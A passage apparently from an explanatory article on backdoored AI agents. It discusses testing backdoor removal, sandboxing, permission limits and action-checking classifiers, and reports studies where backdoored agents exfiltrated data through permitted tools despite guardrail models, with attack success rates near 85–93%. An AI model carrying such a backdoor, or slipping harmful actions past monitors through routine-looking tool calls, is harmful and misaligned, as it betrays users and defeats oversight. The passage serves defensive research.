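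The twenty backdoors chosen for the test may not resemble the one an attacker plants, so removing them would be some evidence of safety, but if they survived, that would be stronger evidence of danger. The developer would also have to keep the triggers secret and choose payloads that are harmless if a user finds a trigger. Making a chat model switch languages is fairly safe, but a payload that is a command would have to do nothing even if an agent ran it.

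### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider controls on the deployed agent more practical than guaranteeing clean data, since no method reliably finds or removes every backdoor. The agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a bad command, with only the permissions its task requires. The system can restrict the agent to approved operations or require a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can also check each action before it runs.

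The classifier is probably the weakest of these. Boisvert and colleagues tested each of two guardrail models on their backdoored agents as the agents worked. On the customer-service tasks, the attack still succeeded every time. On the web tasks, it succeeded 91.7% of the time without a guardrail, 84.6% with one and 92.7% with the other. The agent sent the stolen data through a tool it was allowed to use, and a single call to such a tool can look routine.

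Fixed permissions can block an attack that nobody has recognised. An agent that cannot contact unknown servers cannot send data to them, whatever is in its weights. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, and it cannot inherit a backdoor from the base model. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead choose a payload that deletes data, changes permissions or sends an email through an approved account. Developers would have to restrict each of these actions separately, and an agent that needs them for its normal work could still misuse them.
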